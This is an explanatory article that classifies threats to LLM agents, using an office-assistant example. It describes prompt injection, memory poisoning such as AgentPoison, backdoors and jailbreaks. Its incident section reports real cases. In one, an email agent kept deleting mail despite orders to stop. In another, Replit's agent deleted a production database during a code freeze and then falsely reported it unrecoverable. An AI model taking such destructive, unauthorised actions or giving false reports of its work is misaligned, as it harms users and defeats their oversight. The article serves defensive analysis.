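# Intrinsic and extrinsic threats to foundation agents

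## How a foundation agent works and what can threaten it

A foundation agent uses a large pretrained model, usually a language model, to perceive, plan, remember and act through tools over many steps. Examples include coding assistants that write and run software and assistants that handle a person's mail and calendar. Such an agent can do harm because of a flaw in its design, training or configuration (an intrinsic threat) or because somebody attacks it (an extrinsic threat). Researchers differ on where to draw the line between the two.

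The term "foundation agent" is new, but its meaning has already changed. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used it for a generalist decision-making model that did not yet exist, one that would move between robotics, games and health care as language models move between topics. A year later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, applied it to the agents that language models had made possible, and ended their survey with the "intrinsic and extrinsic security threats" to these agents. By their definition, as RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2025) describes it, a foundation agent has evolving goals, a model of the world, and even emotional states. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, use a less demanding definition that fits products already in use. It requires a general-purpose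 model that makes the decisions, plus perception, planning, tool use and memory.

### The agent loop

The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns the output into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way.

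The harness first assembles a prompt, the whole text that the model will receive. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the surroundings and the user's request. Software converts the prompt into tokens, numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and the model generates new tokens in reply. If the reply is a message to the user, the turn is over. Otherwise it is a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a program, such as one that opens a file or searches for a name. The model cannot run programs itself, so the harness runs the program, appends the result to the prompt as a new observation, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, sometimes after hundreds of calls. The plan is part of the same text, and Codex has a tool used only to keep a written plan up to date.

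In each round, the agent sends the model the whole conversation so far. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so a document that the agent opened in the second round is still part of the model's input in the twentieth. The context window limits how long the conversation can get. It is the maximum number of tokens, counting both input and output, that the model can handle in one call. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the accumulated items with a shorter list meant to represent them.

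Memory lets an agent use information beyond that limit and carry it from one session to the next. Some of this memory is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the rest is in a store outside the model. In the simplest of several designs that Huang and colleagues describe, the agent keeps text notes and selects a few for each new prompt. A more common design turns each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the entries whose vectors are closest to that of the current query. Both designs put the retrieved text in the prompt, so an old note influences the agent in the same way as a new email.

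### An office assistant pays an invoice

Suppose an assistant works for a small architecture practice. It reads the firm's email, keeps long-term notes, can pay from the firm's bank account, and consults a second agent that does the bookkeeping. A software company developed the assistant, and the firm's director configured it and added a rule that any payment above €1,000 needs her approval. One morning the office manager asks it to pay Brandt, a repair company, for fixing the printer if the invoice amount is right.

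The harness puts the developer's instructions, the director's rule, the tool list and this request into a prompt. The model replies with a call to search the mail for "Brandt", and the harness adds the result to the prompt, an email with an invoice for €480. The model writes a short plan to check the agreed price, check that nobody has paid already, and then pay. It requests a search of the notes, which finds a note from March with a quote of €480 and Brandt's account number. It then asks the bookkeeping agent, which answers that the invoice is still open. The amount is below €1,000 and matches the quote, so the model requests the payment, and the bank's software returns a confirmation. The model requests a tool call to save a note that the firm has paid Brandt, then writes a message telling the office manager the same. The task took six calls to the model and five to tools.

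A mistake anywhere in that chain would do more harm than the same mistake in a chat. If a chatbot gives the wrong account number, the office manager has a chance to notice before she pays, but the assistant sends the money itself. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for the difference that apply here. Nobody can filter out an action after it has happened, as they could a bad sentence. Errors also build on each other over many steps. Finally, an action changes the surroundings the agent observes next. If the assistant saves the wrong account number in its notes, next month's payment goes to the same place, and the bookkeeping agent records both payments as settled. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, calls for extra care with such tool calls, and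 its examples include ordinary actions like sending an email or deleting a file.

### Whose instructions count

An agent's principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it is meant to follow. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic distinguishes principals from people whose interests merely deserve weight. Brandt is in the second group, so the assistant should not cheat the company but does not work for it.

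Principals are also ranked. OpenAI puts its own fixed rules first, then its system messages, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Default guidelines come below these, and context alone is enough to override them. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives a similar order of developer, operator, user and environment, but counts the environment as the lowest principal. This is an odd use of the word, because an agent should not take orders from a web page at any rank. It is clearer to call everything that does not come from a principal "untrusted content".

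| Text in the assistant's context | Who wrote it | May it give instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The software company (developer) | Yes |
| €1,000 rule | The firm's director (operator) | Yes, within the developer's rules |
| Request to pay Brandt | The office manager (user) | Yes, within the rules of both |
| Email with the invoice | Brandt, or someone using Brandt's name | No |
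| Reply about the open invoice | The bookkeeping agent | No |
| Payment confirmation | The bank's software | No |
| Note from March | The assistant, from an earlier email | No |

Untrusted content can still be useful. The assistant has to read Brandt's email to learn what the company is charging, since the figure in the note from March is only a quote. But the assistant must not let the email change the task. A principal can give the email some authority, for instance by asking the assistant to do whatever Brandt requests in it, and the assistant then has to work out how far that authority extends.

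The notes in the table are hard to classify because one may record a standing request from the office manager and another a sentence from a stranger's email, and the harness may copy both into the prompt in the same form.

### One stream of text

The model receives only the contents of the table's first column, joined end to end. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the input as a single stream of tokens in which system instructions, user requests, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning follow one another. Short markers called role tags surround each stretch of text and indicate whether it came from the system, the user or a tool. The model learns during training to give weight to these tags, but nothing in its architecture forces it to do so.

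Databases once had a similar problem and largely solved it. A program can send a database the command and the user's data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that language models offer no equivalent, because they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token. An outsider can therefore attempt indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in untrusted content so that the agent obeys them as if a principal had given them.

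Ye and colleagues tested how strongly role tags affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, run through the open model gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the probe rated the model's reasoning as 85 per cent likely to be reasoning, on average. The figure was 83 per cent with all tags removed and 85 per cent with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. The wording had outweighed the tags, and an outsider can imitate the wording even though they cannot change the tags. This was only one conversation, but tests on further models showed the same tendency.

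It is less clear whether models will always confuse instructions with data. David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. An ordinary model turns a given token into the same internal vector whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the vectors of data tokens, so that instructions and data differ from the first layer onward. Models with this change separated the two better, even without special safety training. This still falls far short of the database's guarantee, but it suggests that the confusion comes from how developers now build language models and is not inherent to them.

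### Faults, attacks and failures

A fault is a defect in the agent or in the system around it, such as a payment tool that never compares the account number with the payee's name. A failure occurs when the agent does something its principals did not legitimately want, such as sending money to the wrong account. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure. A vulnerability is a property that an attack can exploit, and an attack is a deliberate attempt to make the agent act against its principals' legitimate wishes or reveal what it should not. The payment tool's missing check is both a fault and a vulnerability. An office assistant's ability to read mail from strangers is also a vulnerability, but it is not a defect, because the assistant needs to read such mail to do its job.

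Chu describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Someone who sends the firm a forged invoice is outside the system, knows only what the assistant visibly does, wants to change its behaviour, and tries once. Someone who tampers with the model before the software company installs it is in a far stronger position. Either attack may cause no failure. The assistant can also fail without being attacked, for example when the model misreads a digit and the firm overpays.

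That last contrast is between safety, which concerns harm without an adversary, and security, which concerns harm caused by one. The loss to the firm may be the same in both cases, which is why Li and colleagues classify certain tool-related harms by root cause rather than by visible outcome. But the two kinds of risk require different reasoning. If the assistant misreads one invoice in ten thousand, the director can estimate her losses and perhaps accept them. An adversary who discovers which layout causes the misreading will send that layout every time, so she can no longer use the old average to predict her losses. The field uses the two terms more loosely. The "safety benchmarks" that Li and colleagues survey include many tests of resistance to attack, and OpenAI's rules place misalignment, misunderstood requests and deception by a third party under the single heading of misaligned goals.

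Researchers usually measure resistance to attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Suppose testers give the office assistant five tasks and send four crafted emails during each. Three of the 20 emails produce a payment, two of them during the same task. The rate is 3/20, or 15 per cent, per attempt, and 2/5, or 40 per cent, per task, so a reported rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is stated. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page while it had access to a file of secrets, ran 100 attacks, and counted a success only when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Standard injections succeeded 0 to 2 per cent of the time against every model but one, against which they succeeded 26 per cent of the time.

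If each attempt to attack an agent has a 2 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real attempts are not independent (the same email sent twice will tend to get the same result), so the true figure may be well below that, or above it if the attacker learns from each refusal.

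Crimes that people commit with an agent are a separate subject from threats to the agent itself. Chu leaves out malware writing and automated phishing (the mass sending of deceptive messages), saying that a separate literature covers them. The agent may be working just as its user wishes, and the victim is someone else. Often nobody has to attack the agent first. Without any trick to get round its rules, the older model GPT-4o completed 48 to 55 per cent of the tasks in AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks that Li and colleagues discuss.

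A jailbreak, an input by which the agent's own user gets it to break its safety rules, falls under both subjects. If the office manager tricks the assistant into sending forged invoices to the firm's clients, this is an attack on the agent because it defeats the legitimate wishes of the developer and the director. It is also fraud, as it would be if she had typed the invoices herself.

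## Where the line between intrinsic and extrinsic is drawn

Researchers use "intrinsic" in three ways when they classify threats to an agent. Some classify by location and call a threat intrinsic if the weak component is inside the agent. Others classify by cause and call it intrinsic if there is no attacker. Others classify by route and call it intrinsic if the harm does not reach the agent through an interaction with something outside it. Few say which meaning they intend, and several mix two.

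Some threats are classified the same way whether the line is drawn by location, cause or route. If the office assistant adds up an invoice wrongly and overpays, the threat is intrinsic by all three criteria, because the weak component is the model, nobody attacked it, and nothing from outside caused the error. The classification depends on the criterion if a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions and the assistant pays the stranger. This threat is intrinsic by location, because the weak component is still the model, which mistook data for instructions. It is extrinsic by cause, because there is an attacker, and by route, because the instructions came in by email.

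### Two definitions that overlap

Liu and colleagues popularised the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for threats to foundation agents. The first version of their survey, from March 2025, divides an agent into a brain (the language model), perception (whatever takes in text, images, sound or sensor readings) and action (the use of tools). Intrinsic threats stem from vulnerabilities in these parts. Extrinsic threats arise when the agent interacts with its memory, its environment or other agents, including human operators. Both terms remain in the abstract of the August 2025 revision.

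An attack can be both intrinsic and extrinsic, because intrinsic threats are defined by where the weakness is and extrinsic threats by how the attack arrives. Indirect prompt injection meets both definitions, since it exploits a weakness in the model and arrives through a web page or an email. Liu and colleagues list it as intrinsic, together with jailbreaks, poisoned training data and attempts to extract private data from the model. They also list supply-chain attacks as intrinsic, under threats to action, although they describe these as attacks on the outside services an agent relies on rather than on the agent itself. One work on malicious web pages appears in three of their lists, as a backdoor and a supply-chain attack among the intrinsic threats and as a danger of the digital environment among the extrinsic ones.

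In this survey, both intrinsic and extrinsic threats can arise with or without an attacker. For example, the extrinsic threats include walking robots whose learned gait does not suit the ground they walk on. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers had to reset such a system by hand more than 100 times after it fell without being pushed.

The survey's formulas come closer to a distinction by cause than its chapter headings do. Let x be the agent's legitimate input and z the text that an attacker adds, so that the model receives x ⊕ z, the two joined together. Let R\*(y | x, A) be an ideal score for how well an output y meets a set of safety standards A. The attacker wants y\*, the output with the lowest score, and searches for the addition that makes it most probable:

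z\* = argmin over z of −log P(y\* | x ⊕ z)

For misalignment, Liu and colleagues instead measure the gap between the ideal score and R, the score that they actually observe from the model:

Δ(y, x) = | R\*(y | x, A) − R(y | x, A) |

Unlike the formula for misalignment, the formula for injection contains a variable, z, that someone chooses to do harm. A tester can therefore estimate the misalignment gap by sampling ordinary inputs, but testing for injection requires searching for z as an attacker would.

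The survey's text then blurs the difference again by counting "capability-misused" as one of its two kinds of misalignment. This is where somebody uses a harmless agent's abilities for a bad end, such as writing phishing emails. An agent can do that without having any wrong goal of its own. The term "misalignment" is better reserved for a difference between the goals an agent actually pursues and those its principals intended.

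### Which side memory is on

AgentPoison is an attack on an agent's memory store. The attacker plants entries in the store and tunes a trigger so that queries containing it retrieve those entries, while other queries work as usual. Liu and colleagues list the attack twice, as intrinsic under poisoning of the brain and as extrinsic under memory. Yu, Meng and colleagues (2025) list it as intrinsic in *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* because they count memory as part of the agent, along with the brain and the tools. The two surveys came out in the same month and share an author, Xinfeng Li.

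A year earlier, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2024) had placed memory outside the agent in *AI Agents Under Threat*. They call perception, brain and action "intra-execution", and the agent's dealings with memory, environment and other agents "interaction". They say they sort threats by the position of the source, but they treat memory as an external resource because most of its security risks come from retrieving outside material, which is an argument about the route a threat takes. This argument works well for a store of downloaded documents but less well for the office assistant's notes, which the assistant writes itself, though a sentence in a note may have come from a stranger's email.

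Memory and tools can also reasonably be counted as intrinsic. Yu and colleagues picture the agent as an independent entity with human-like cognition, and the memory of such an entity would presumably be part of it. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) also lists memory and tools among an agent's four core components, and names memory as what distinguishes an agent from a language model alone. Either classification is defensible, because a developer can store the assistant's notes in a file next to the harness or in a database rented from another company, and the model receives the same text either way.

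Moving memory inside doesn't get rid of the double listings. Yu and colleagues count users as extrinsic but discuss jailbreaks, which come from users, as attacks on the brain. In the section on users, they say that most of the relevant work has already come up, and they offer discussion instead of a list of attacks. They also mention Agent Smith, an attack in which a crafted image spreads from one agent to the next, under both intrinsic and extrinsic threats. Deng and colleagues have the same problem with indirect prompt injection, which they introduce as an example of the danger from untrusted external entities but then treat under perception, a part of intra-execution. If the same two labels describe both an attack's origin and the location of the weakness it exploits, an attack that comes from outside and exploits something inside will always fit in two places.

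Deng and colleagues have a better tool in their overview table, which gives the location of each risk in one column and the responsible party in another. Under "brain", the table lists a backdoor and a case of hallucination, meaning false output that a model presents as fact. The responsible party is a malicious data provider for the backdoor and the deployment of the language model for the hallucination. They make a similar distinction for training data, separating toxic material, which usually gets in by accident, from poison that somebody put there on purpose, although both end up in the same weights. According to a count they cite, about 0.2 per cent of the documents in Llama 2's training corpus were toxic.

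### An external fault meets an internal one

Engineers had separated these questions long before language models existed. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out a common vocabulary for reliability and security specialists in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They place an error between the fault and the failure, and define it as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A wrong account number in the assistant's notes is an error. It leads to a failure when the assistant sends money to that account, but if the firm never deals with the payee again, it may stay in the notes for years without effect.

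A fault can be internal or external. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system, and they hold that an external fault cannot cause an error without one. An intrusion therefore involves two faults, though some people conclude that every attack is ultimately an internal flaw. Their example is an exploit, a script that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Running the script is an external, malicious fault that occurs while the system is in use. The flaw might be that the program never checks how much data it copies into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. This fault is internal, dates from development, and is typically not deliberate. There is no good answer to whether the intrusion is intrinsic or extrinsic, because one fault is internal and the other is external.

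For the office assistant, a forged invoice corresponds to the script, and the payment tool's missing name check corresponds to the unchecked buffer.

Location and malicious purpose are two of eight viewpoints from which Avižienis and colleagues classify faults. Others are whether the fault arose in development or in use, whether nature or a person caused it, and whether it affects hardware or software. Each viewpoint has two values, which would give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Many make no sense, since a fault caused by a cosmic ray, for example, cannot be malicious. Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 combinations that are likely.

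All four combinations of location and purpose occur in practice, so the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" alone cannot distinguish them. The payment tool's missing check is an internal, innocent fault. If someone tampers with the model before the software company installs it, the fault is internal and malicious. If a clerk at Brandt mistypes the account number on a real invoice, the fault is external and innocent. A forged invoice is external and malicious.

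Their scheme also shows that the classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A system's boundary is its frontier with its environment, and each component is itself a system with its own boundary. The software company may regard only the model and the harness as its product, while the director depends on a system that also includes the notes, the bank connection and perhaps the bookkeeping agent. Both boundaries are correct because they belong to different systems. Avižienis and colleagues warned that uncertain boundaries make such concepts surprisingly hard to clarify, and the disagreement about memory is an example.

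Their terms fit agents less well in two respects. They class configuration errors as external because the person who sets the parameters belongs to the system's environment. But if the director means to require approval above €1,000 and types €10,000, most people would say the assistant is badly configured, not that it is under outside influence. They also count every vulnerability as a fault, but the assistant needs to be able to read strangers' mail, even though this makes it vulnerable. Their closest category covers protections that designers deliberately leave weak to reduce cost or improve usability.

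### The same mechanism with and without an attacker

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, come closer than the other surveys to sorting threats by cause. Their endogenous threats stem from flaws in the agent itself. Exogenous threats run in one direction, from an external adversary to the agent. Interaction threats arise from feedback loops between the agent and its surroundings. They object that earlier surveys, including those by Deng and Yu, list risks without explaining why they arise, and they trace their own 17 families of threat to six mechanisms. Each family has one main mechanism, and most have others that amplify it.

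| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Classes where it is a main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction boundary collapse | The model takes data for instructions | Exogenous |
| State persistence | Bad information stays in memory and comes back as trusted context | Endogenous, exogenous |
| Authority amplification | A small deviation in text becomes an action with all the agent's permissions | Endogenous, interaction |
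| Untrusted observations | The agent plans on the basis of evidence that it has not checked | All three |
| Error amplification | Small mistakes build up over a long task | Endogenous |
| Multi-agent emergence | Agents that are safe singly do harm together | Interaction |

Half of the mechanisms appear in more than one class. State persistence is the main mechanism both when an agent loses track of a long task and when an attacker poisons its memory. The mechanism alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an attacker caused a failure.

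Xu and colleagues therefore classify a new threat first by its mechanism and then by its origin. For the wrong account number in the notes, the mechanism is state persistence, because the assistant stored the number without recording its source and later trusted it. The origin is endogenous if the model swapped two digits, exogenous if a stranger planted the number, and interaction if the assistant and the bookkeeping agent each copied the other's guess until both treated it as fact. Even without knowing the origin, the director could ask the software company to label every note with its source, and the labels would help her identify it.

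The scheme's categories do not fully separate internal causes from external ones. The interaction class is defined by the route a threat takes, so it includes both social engineering, which requires a deceiver, and collective cognitive bias, which can develop among agents that merely confirm one another's mistakes. The endogenous class also includes attacks. Under perception failure, Xu and colleagues discuss attackers who tamper with image descriptions or use pop-ups to distract an agent. They discuss AgentPoison under the limits of an agent's knowledge, so theirs is another taxonomy that classes it as internal.

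### Eight cases

The table below applies the three meanings to the office assistant. A case is intrinsic by location if the weak component is the model, perception or a tool, as in the survey by Liu and colleagues. Three entries depend on whether memory is part of the agent.

| Case | By location | By cause | By route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds up an invoice wrongly | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
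| Hidden instructions in an email make the assistant pay a stranger | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| The office manager tricks the assistant into forging invoices | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Brandt's clerk mistypes the account number, and the payment tool does not check it | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Somebody tampers with the model before installation so that it misdirects payments from a set date | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
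| A stranger's email plants a false account number in the notes | Depends on memory | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| The model swaps two digits when it saves a note, and pays the wrong account a month later | Depends on memory | Intrinsic | Depends on memory |
| The assistant and the bookkeeping agent each take the other's guess as confirmation, and the firm pays twice | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |

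The three meanings give the same label to only two of the eight cases. One is always the wrong sum. The other is the planted number (extrinsic) if memory is outside the agent, or the swapped digits (intrinsic) if memory is inside it. Only the column for cause stays the same either way.

The last case shows another difficulty with classifying threats by location. Each agent may work as its developer designed it, while the weakness lies in the arrangement between them. That weakness is extrinsic to the assistant alone, but the director would count it as intrinsic if she regards the pair as one system.

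### Sorting by cause

The clearest usage sorts threats by cause. Intrinsic threats are possible intrinsic failures, meaning harmful behaviour that results from the agent's own design, training or configuration, with no attacker involved. Extrinsic threats are possible external attacks, meaning deliberate attempts to turn the agent against its principals. "External" refers to the attacker's purpose, not location, so a programmer at the software company who plants a backdoor has made an external attack, even though both the programmer and the backdoor are inside.

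Sorting threats by cause doesn't require people to agree on the boundary first. The swapped digits are an accidental error wherever the software company stores its notes. Cause also affects what happens after a repair. If the company improves how the assistant reads digits, nobody is behind the old misreadings to look for a way round the improvement, whereas a stranger who sends forged invoices may well look for one.

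This usage is close to how many practitioners divide the subject. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, separates attacks by malicious actors from accidental harm through misaligned actions. Elsewhere, however, it also counts actions that result from prompt injection as misaligned. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a similar convention that distinguishes safety from security by whether the input is malicious. He adds that the convention is not universal and that the line can blur.

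His example is a user who unknowingly asks a chatbot for something its designers meant to forbid. Models also sometimes refuse harmless requests, which gives users a reason to rephrase them. Neither user is an attacker by the definition above, because neither is deliberately working against the developer's wishes. If the office manager innocently asks the assistant to pay €1,500 and it pays without the director's approval, that is an intrinsic failure. If she knew the rule and disguised the request to get round it, the same payment would be the result of a jailbreak. The definition is clear enough here, but applying it requires knowing what she knew and wanted, which may not be clear from the text of her request. This is the main disadvantage of sorting by cause, and sorting by location avoids it.

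Honest errors from outside the agent are harder to classify. Brandt's clerk mistyped the number without meaning harm, so it was not an attack. The table counts the case as intrinsic because the payment tool should have compared the number with the payee's name and did not. If the assistant had made every reasonable check and the number had still looked right, its design would not be to blame. The wrong payment would then be an accident, neither an intrinsic failure nor the result of an external attack.

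Location is still worth recording because it shows where a repair can go. A name check in the payment tool would stop both the clerk's mistake and the simpler forgeries. The Frontier Model Forum likewise notes that the layers it discusses as protection against attacks may help prevent accidental harm. A useful account of an incident therefore gives both the cause and the weak component, for example "an external attack through a vulnerability in the payment tool". Liu and colleagues would call that incident intrinsic, so anyone who compares their lists with work that sorts by cause has to convert between the two classifications.

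## Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can pursue the goal its principals gave it and still do harm by misreading an invoice or losing track of a rule. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes such agents as "failing incompetently". Agents that "fail competently" pursue goals of their own, which is closer to misalignment.

Examples of agents failing through incompetence are easy to find. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The count doesn't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks they finished without trouble.

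### Misread inputs

Suppose the architecture practice deals with two companies called Brandt, one that repairs printers and one that supplies paper. The office manager asks the assistant to pay "the Brandt invoice". She means the repair company, but the assistant finds the paper supplier's email first and pays that company without checking with her. Xu and colleagues consider such errors of meaning more destructive than errors of syntax. One reason is that a badly formed tool call usually returns an error message, so the model can correct it in the next round, whereas a payment to the wrong company returns a confirmation that doesn't alert the model to the mistake.

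An agent's tools can also mislead it. In September 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 project files, although the user had told it to modify only a test copy. The deletion took 103 seconds, which left the user little time to notice. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the agent misread where one directory ended and another began, and so misjudged which files the instruction covered. The cause was a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause.

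### Hallucination

Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination. In a knowledge-conflict hallucination, the model contradicts established facts, for example by naming the wrong winner of the 2020 US presidential election. In a context-conflict hallucination, the model contradicts the prompt or adds something the prompt does not support. In their example, a description of a beach photograph mentions a surfboard that is not in the picture.

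The office assistant could make either mistake. It might apply a tax rate that has never existed, or tell the office manager that Brandt's email offers a discount when the email doesn't mention one. She can catch the invented discount by reading the email, but she needs an outside source to check the tax rate. A statement without support in the prompt can still be true, so a check against the prompt alone will sometimes flag correct statements.

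Liu and colleagues also propose a number, H, to measure the risk of hallucination. It concerns attention, the step in which a language model builds a new representation of each token out of the others. Each token i has an embedding eᵢ, a vector that represents it. The model multiplies the embeddings by three matrices that it learned in training, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and calculates how much weight token i gives to token j:

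Aᵢⱼ = exp(W_Q eᵢ · W_K eⱼ) / Σₜ exp(W_Q eᵢ · W_K eₜ)

The new representation of token i is the weighted sum oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V eⱼ. Now add to each eᵢ a small vector δᵢ, no longer than some limit ε, and calculate the weights again. In the survey's formula, the change enters only through the W_Q term, so the tokens that token i draws on stay as they were and only their weights shift. If the result is õᵢ, then

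H = Σᵢ ‖õᵢ − oᵢ‖²

H is the total change in the model's internal representations caused by a small disturbance. Liu and colleagues reason that a large change can make the model predict wrong tokens, which makes hallucination more likely.

A small example shows that H measures sensitivity, not truth. Suppose a token draws on only two others, the right invoice amount and a wrong one, which W_V turns into the numbers 1 and 0. In one prompt, the right amount has a score (the product inside the exponential) of 2 and the wrong amount a score of 1, so o = 0.731. A disturbance changes the scores to 1.8 and 1.2, which lowers o to 0.646 and adds about 0.007 to H. In a second prompt, the wrong amount has a score of 6 and the right one a score of 0. A disturbance narrows the gap by the same amount, changing the scores to 5.8 and 0.2, but o rises only from 0.0025 to 0.0037, which adds about 0.0000015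 to H. The token gives most of its weight to the right amount in the first prompt and almost all of it to the wrong amount in the second, yet the first prompt adds about 5,000 times as much to H.

The formula contains no term for the facts or for the documents in the prompt, so H does not measure whether an answer agrees with either. A model that has thoroughly learned a false tax rate will repeat it under any small disturbance. H also grows with the number of tokens and depends on the chosen disturbance, so values from different prompts are hard to compare. It might still help a developer find answers that a small disturbance could change and that deserve a second look.

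### Lost instructions

An instruction in the prompt can influence the model only while it stays there. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a context window of 2,048 tokens, so longer conversations lost their beginning. Xu and colleagues describe agents playing Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, that treated a dead player as alive because they lacked context.

Context windows have grown a great deal since then, but long tasks still fill them. The harness then shortens the history, a step called compaction, and has to leave something out. If the shortened version covers thousands of emails but omits one sentence from the user, the next prompt won't include that sentence, and deleting old mail may look like the obvious next step.

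This apparently happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, a personal agent, to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and in her words, "it lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her screenshots show the agent running commands to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. She sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, first asking what it was doing and finally ordering it in capital letters to stop. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

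Compaction explains why the agent no longer had the restriction, but that same compaction cannot have removed the orders to stop, which came later. The harness may have held those orders until the current turn ended, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. It is also unclear why the agent started deleting at all. Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its settings files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told another user she might have missed one. Her test with the small inbox could not have revealed the problem, because the conversation never grew long enough to trigger compaction.

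### Wrong calls and false reports

A model can request the wrong action even when it has read the request correctly and still has all its instructions. It picks a tool by comparing the task with short, plain-language descriptions, and it may confuse similar tools, such as "archive" and "delete" in an email program. It must also fill in the arguments (the values the tool needs) and put the calls in the right order. Xu and colleagues describe "order errors", in which an agent ignores the sequence given in the user's request. The office assistant would make one if it paid Brandt before checking the quote.

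*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a login that failed because an agent used a wrong argument. Another agent had told it to log in to a phone service with an email address as the username. It read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but used the email address anyway. The rule was already in its prompt, and it could have asked the other agent for the number.

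A task ends with a report to the user, which is also only text that the model generates. If the bank's software returns "awaiting approval" and the model writes "paid", an ordinary harness will pass the message on without comparing the two. The office manager then has no reason to check the account, and the false report may also end up in the assistant's notes.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By SaaStr's own account, the agent deleted a production database, one that holds live data, with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It did this during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, although the users had repeated the ban eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran the destructive commands after its queries returned empty results. It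 then told the users that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that they couldn't roll it back. This false report nearly made the accident worse, but the users were able to roll the database back and recover the data.

SaaStr says the agent "lied", in quotation marks, while Replit attributed the false statement to hallucination (SFist, 2025). Replit's explanation is plausible for the statement about recovery, because SaaStr also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Without it, the model made a confident guess. The explanation is less plausible for Lemkin's other complaint, that the agent had fabricated reports and user data, because missing documentation doesn't explain invented users.

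The agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Fortune (2025) reports that it admitted to running unauthorised commands. The transcript can confirm which commands ran, but the agent's claim that it panicked may not explain why it ran them. A model asked to explain a disaster will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the deletion.

### One error in a long task

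The mix-up between the two Brandts shows how a mistake spreads. The assistant chooses the paper supplier's email instead of the repair company's, then searches its notes for the supplier's quote and finds one that matches. The bookkeeping agent confirms that the invoice is open. The assistant pays it and saves a note that the firm has settled "the Brandt invoice". Each later step was correct given the one before, and the two checks confirmed the payment only because both concerned the wrong company. When the repair company sends a reminder, the assistant finds the note and files the reminder as a duplicate.

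Longer tasks are more likely to fail because each step is another chance for a mistake. Suppose each step is right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. The printer payment took 11 steps, counting calls to the model and to tools, so it would succeed with probability p¹¹.

| Reliability of each step | 11 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
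|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right would seem dependable on a short task, such as paying a few invoices, but it would fail most tasks of 200 steps. To complete nine in ten of those longer tasks, it would need to get about 99.95 per cent of steps right, or make one error in roughly 1,900 steps.

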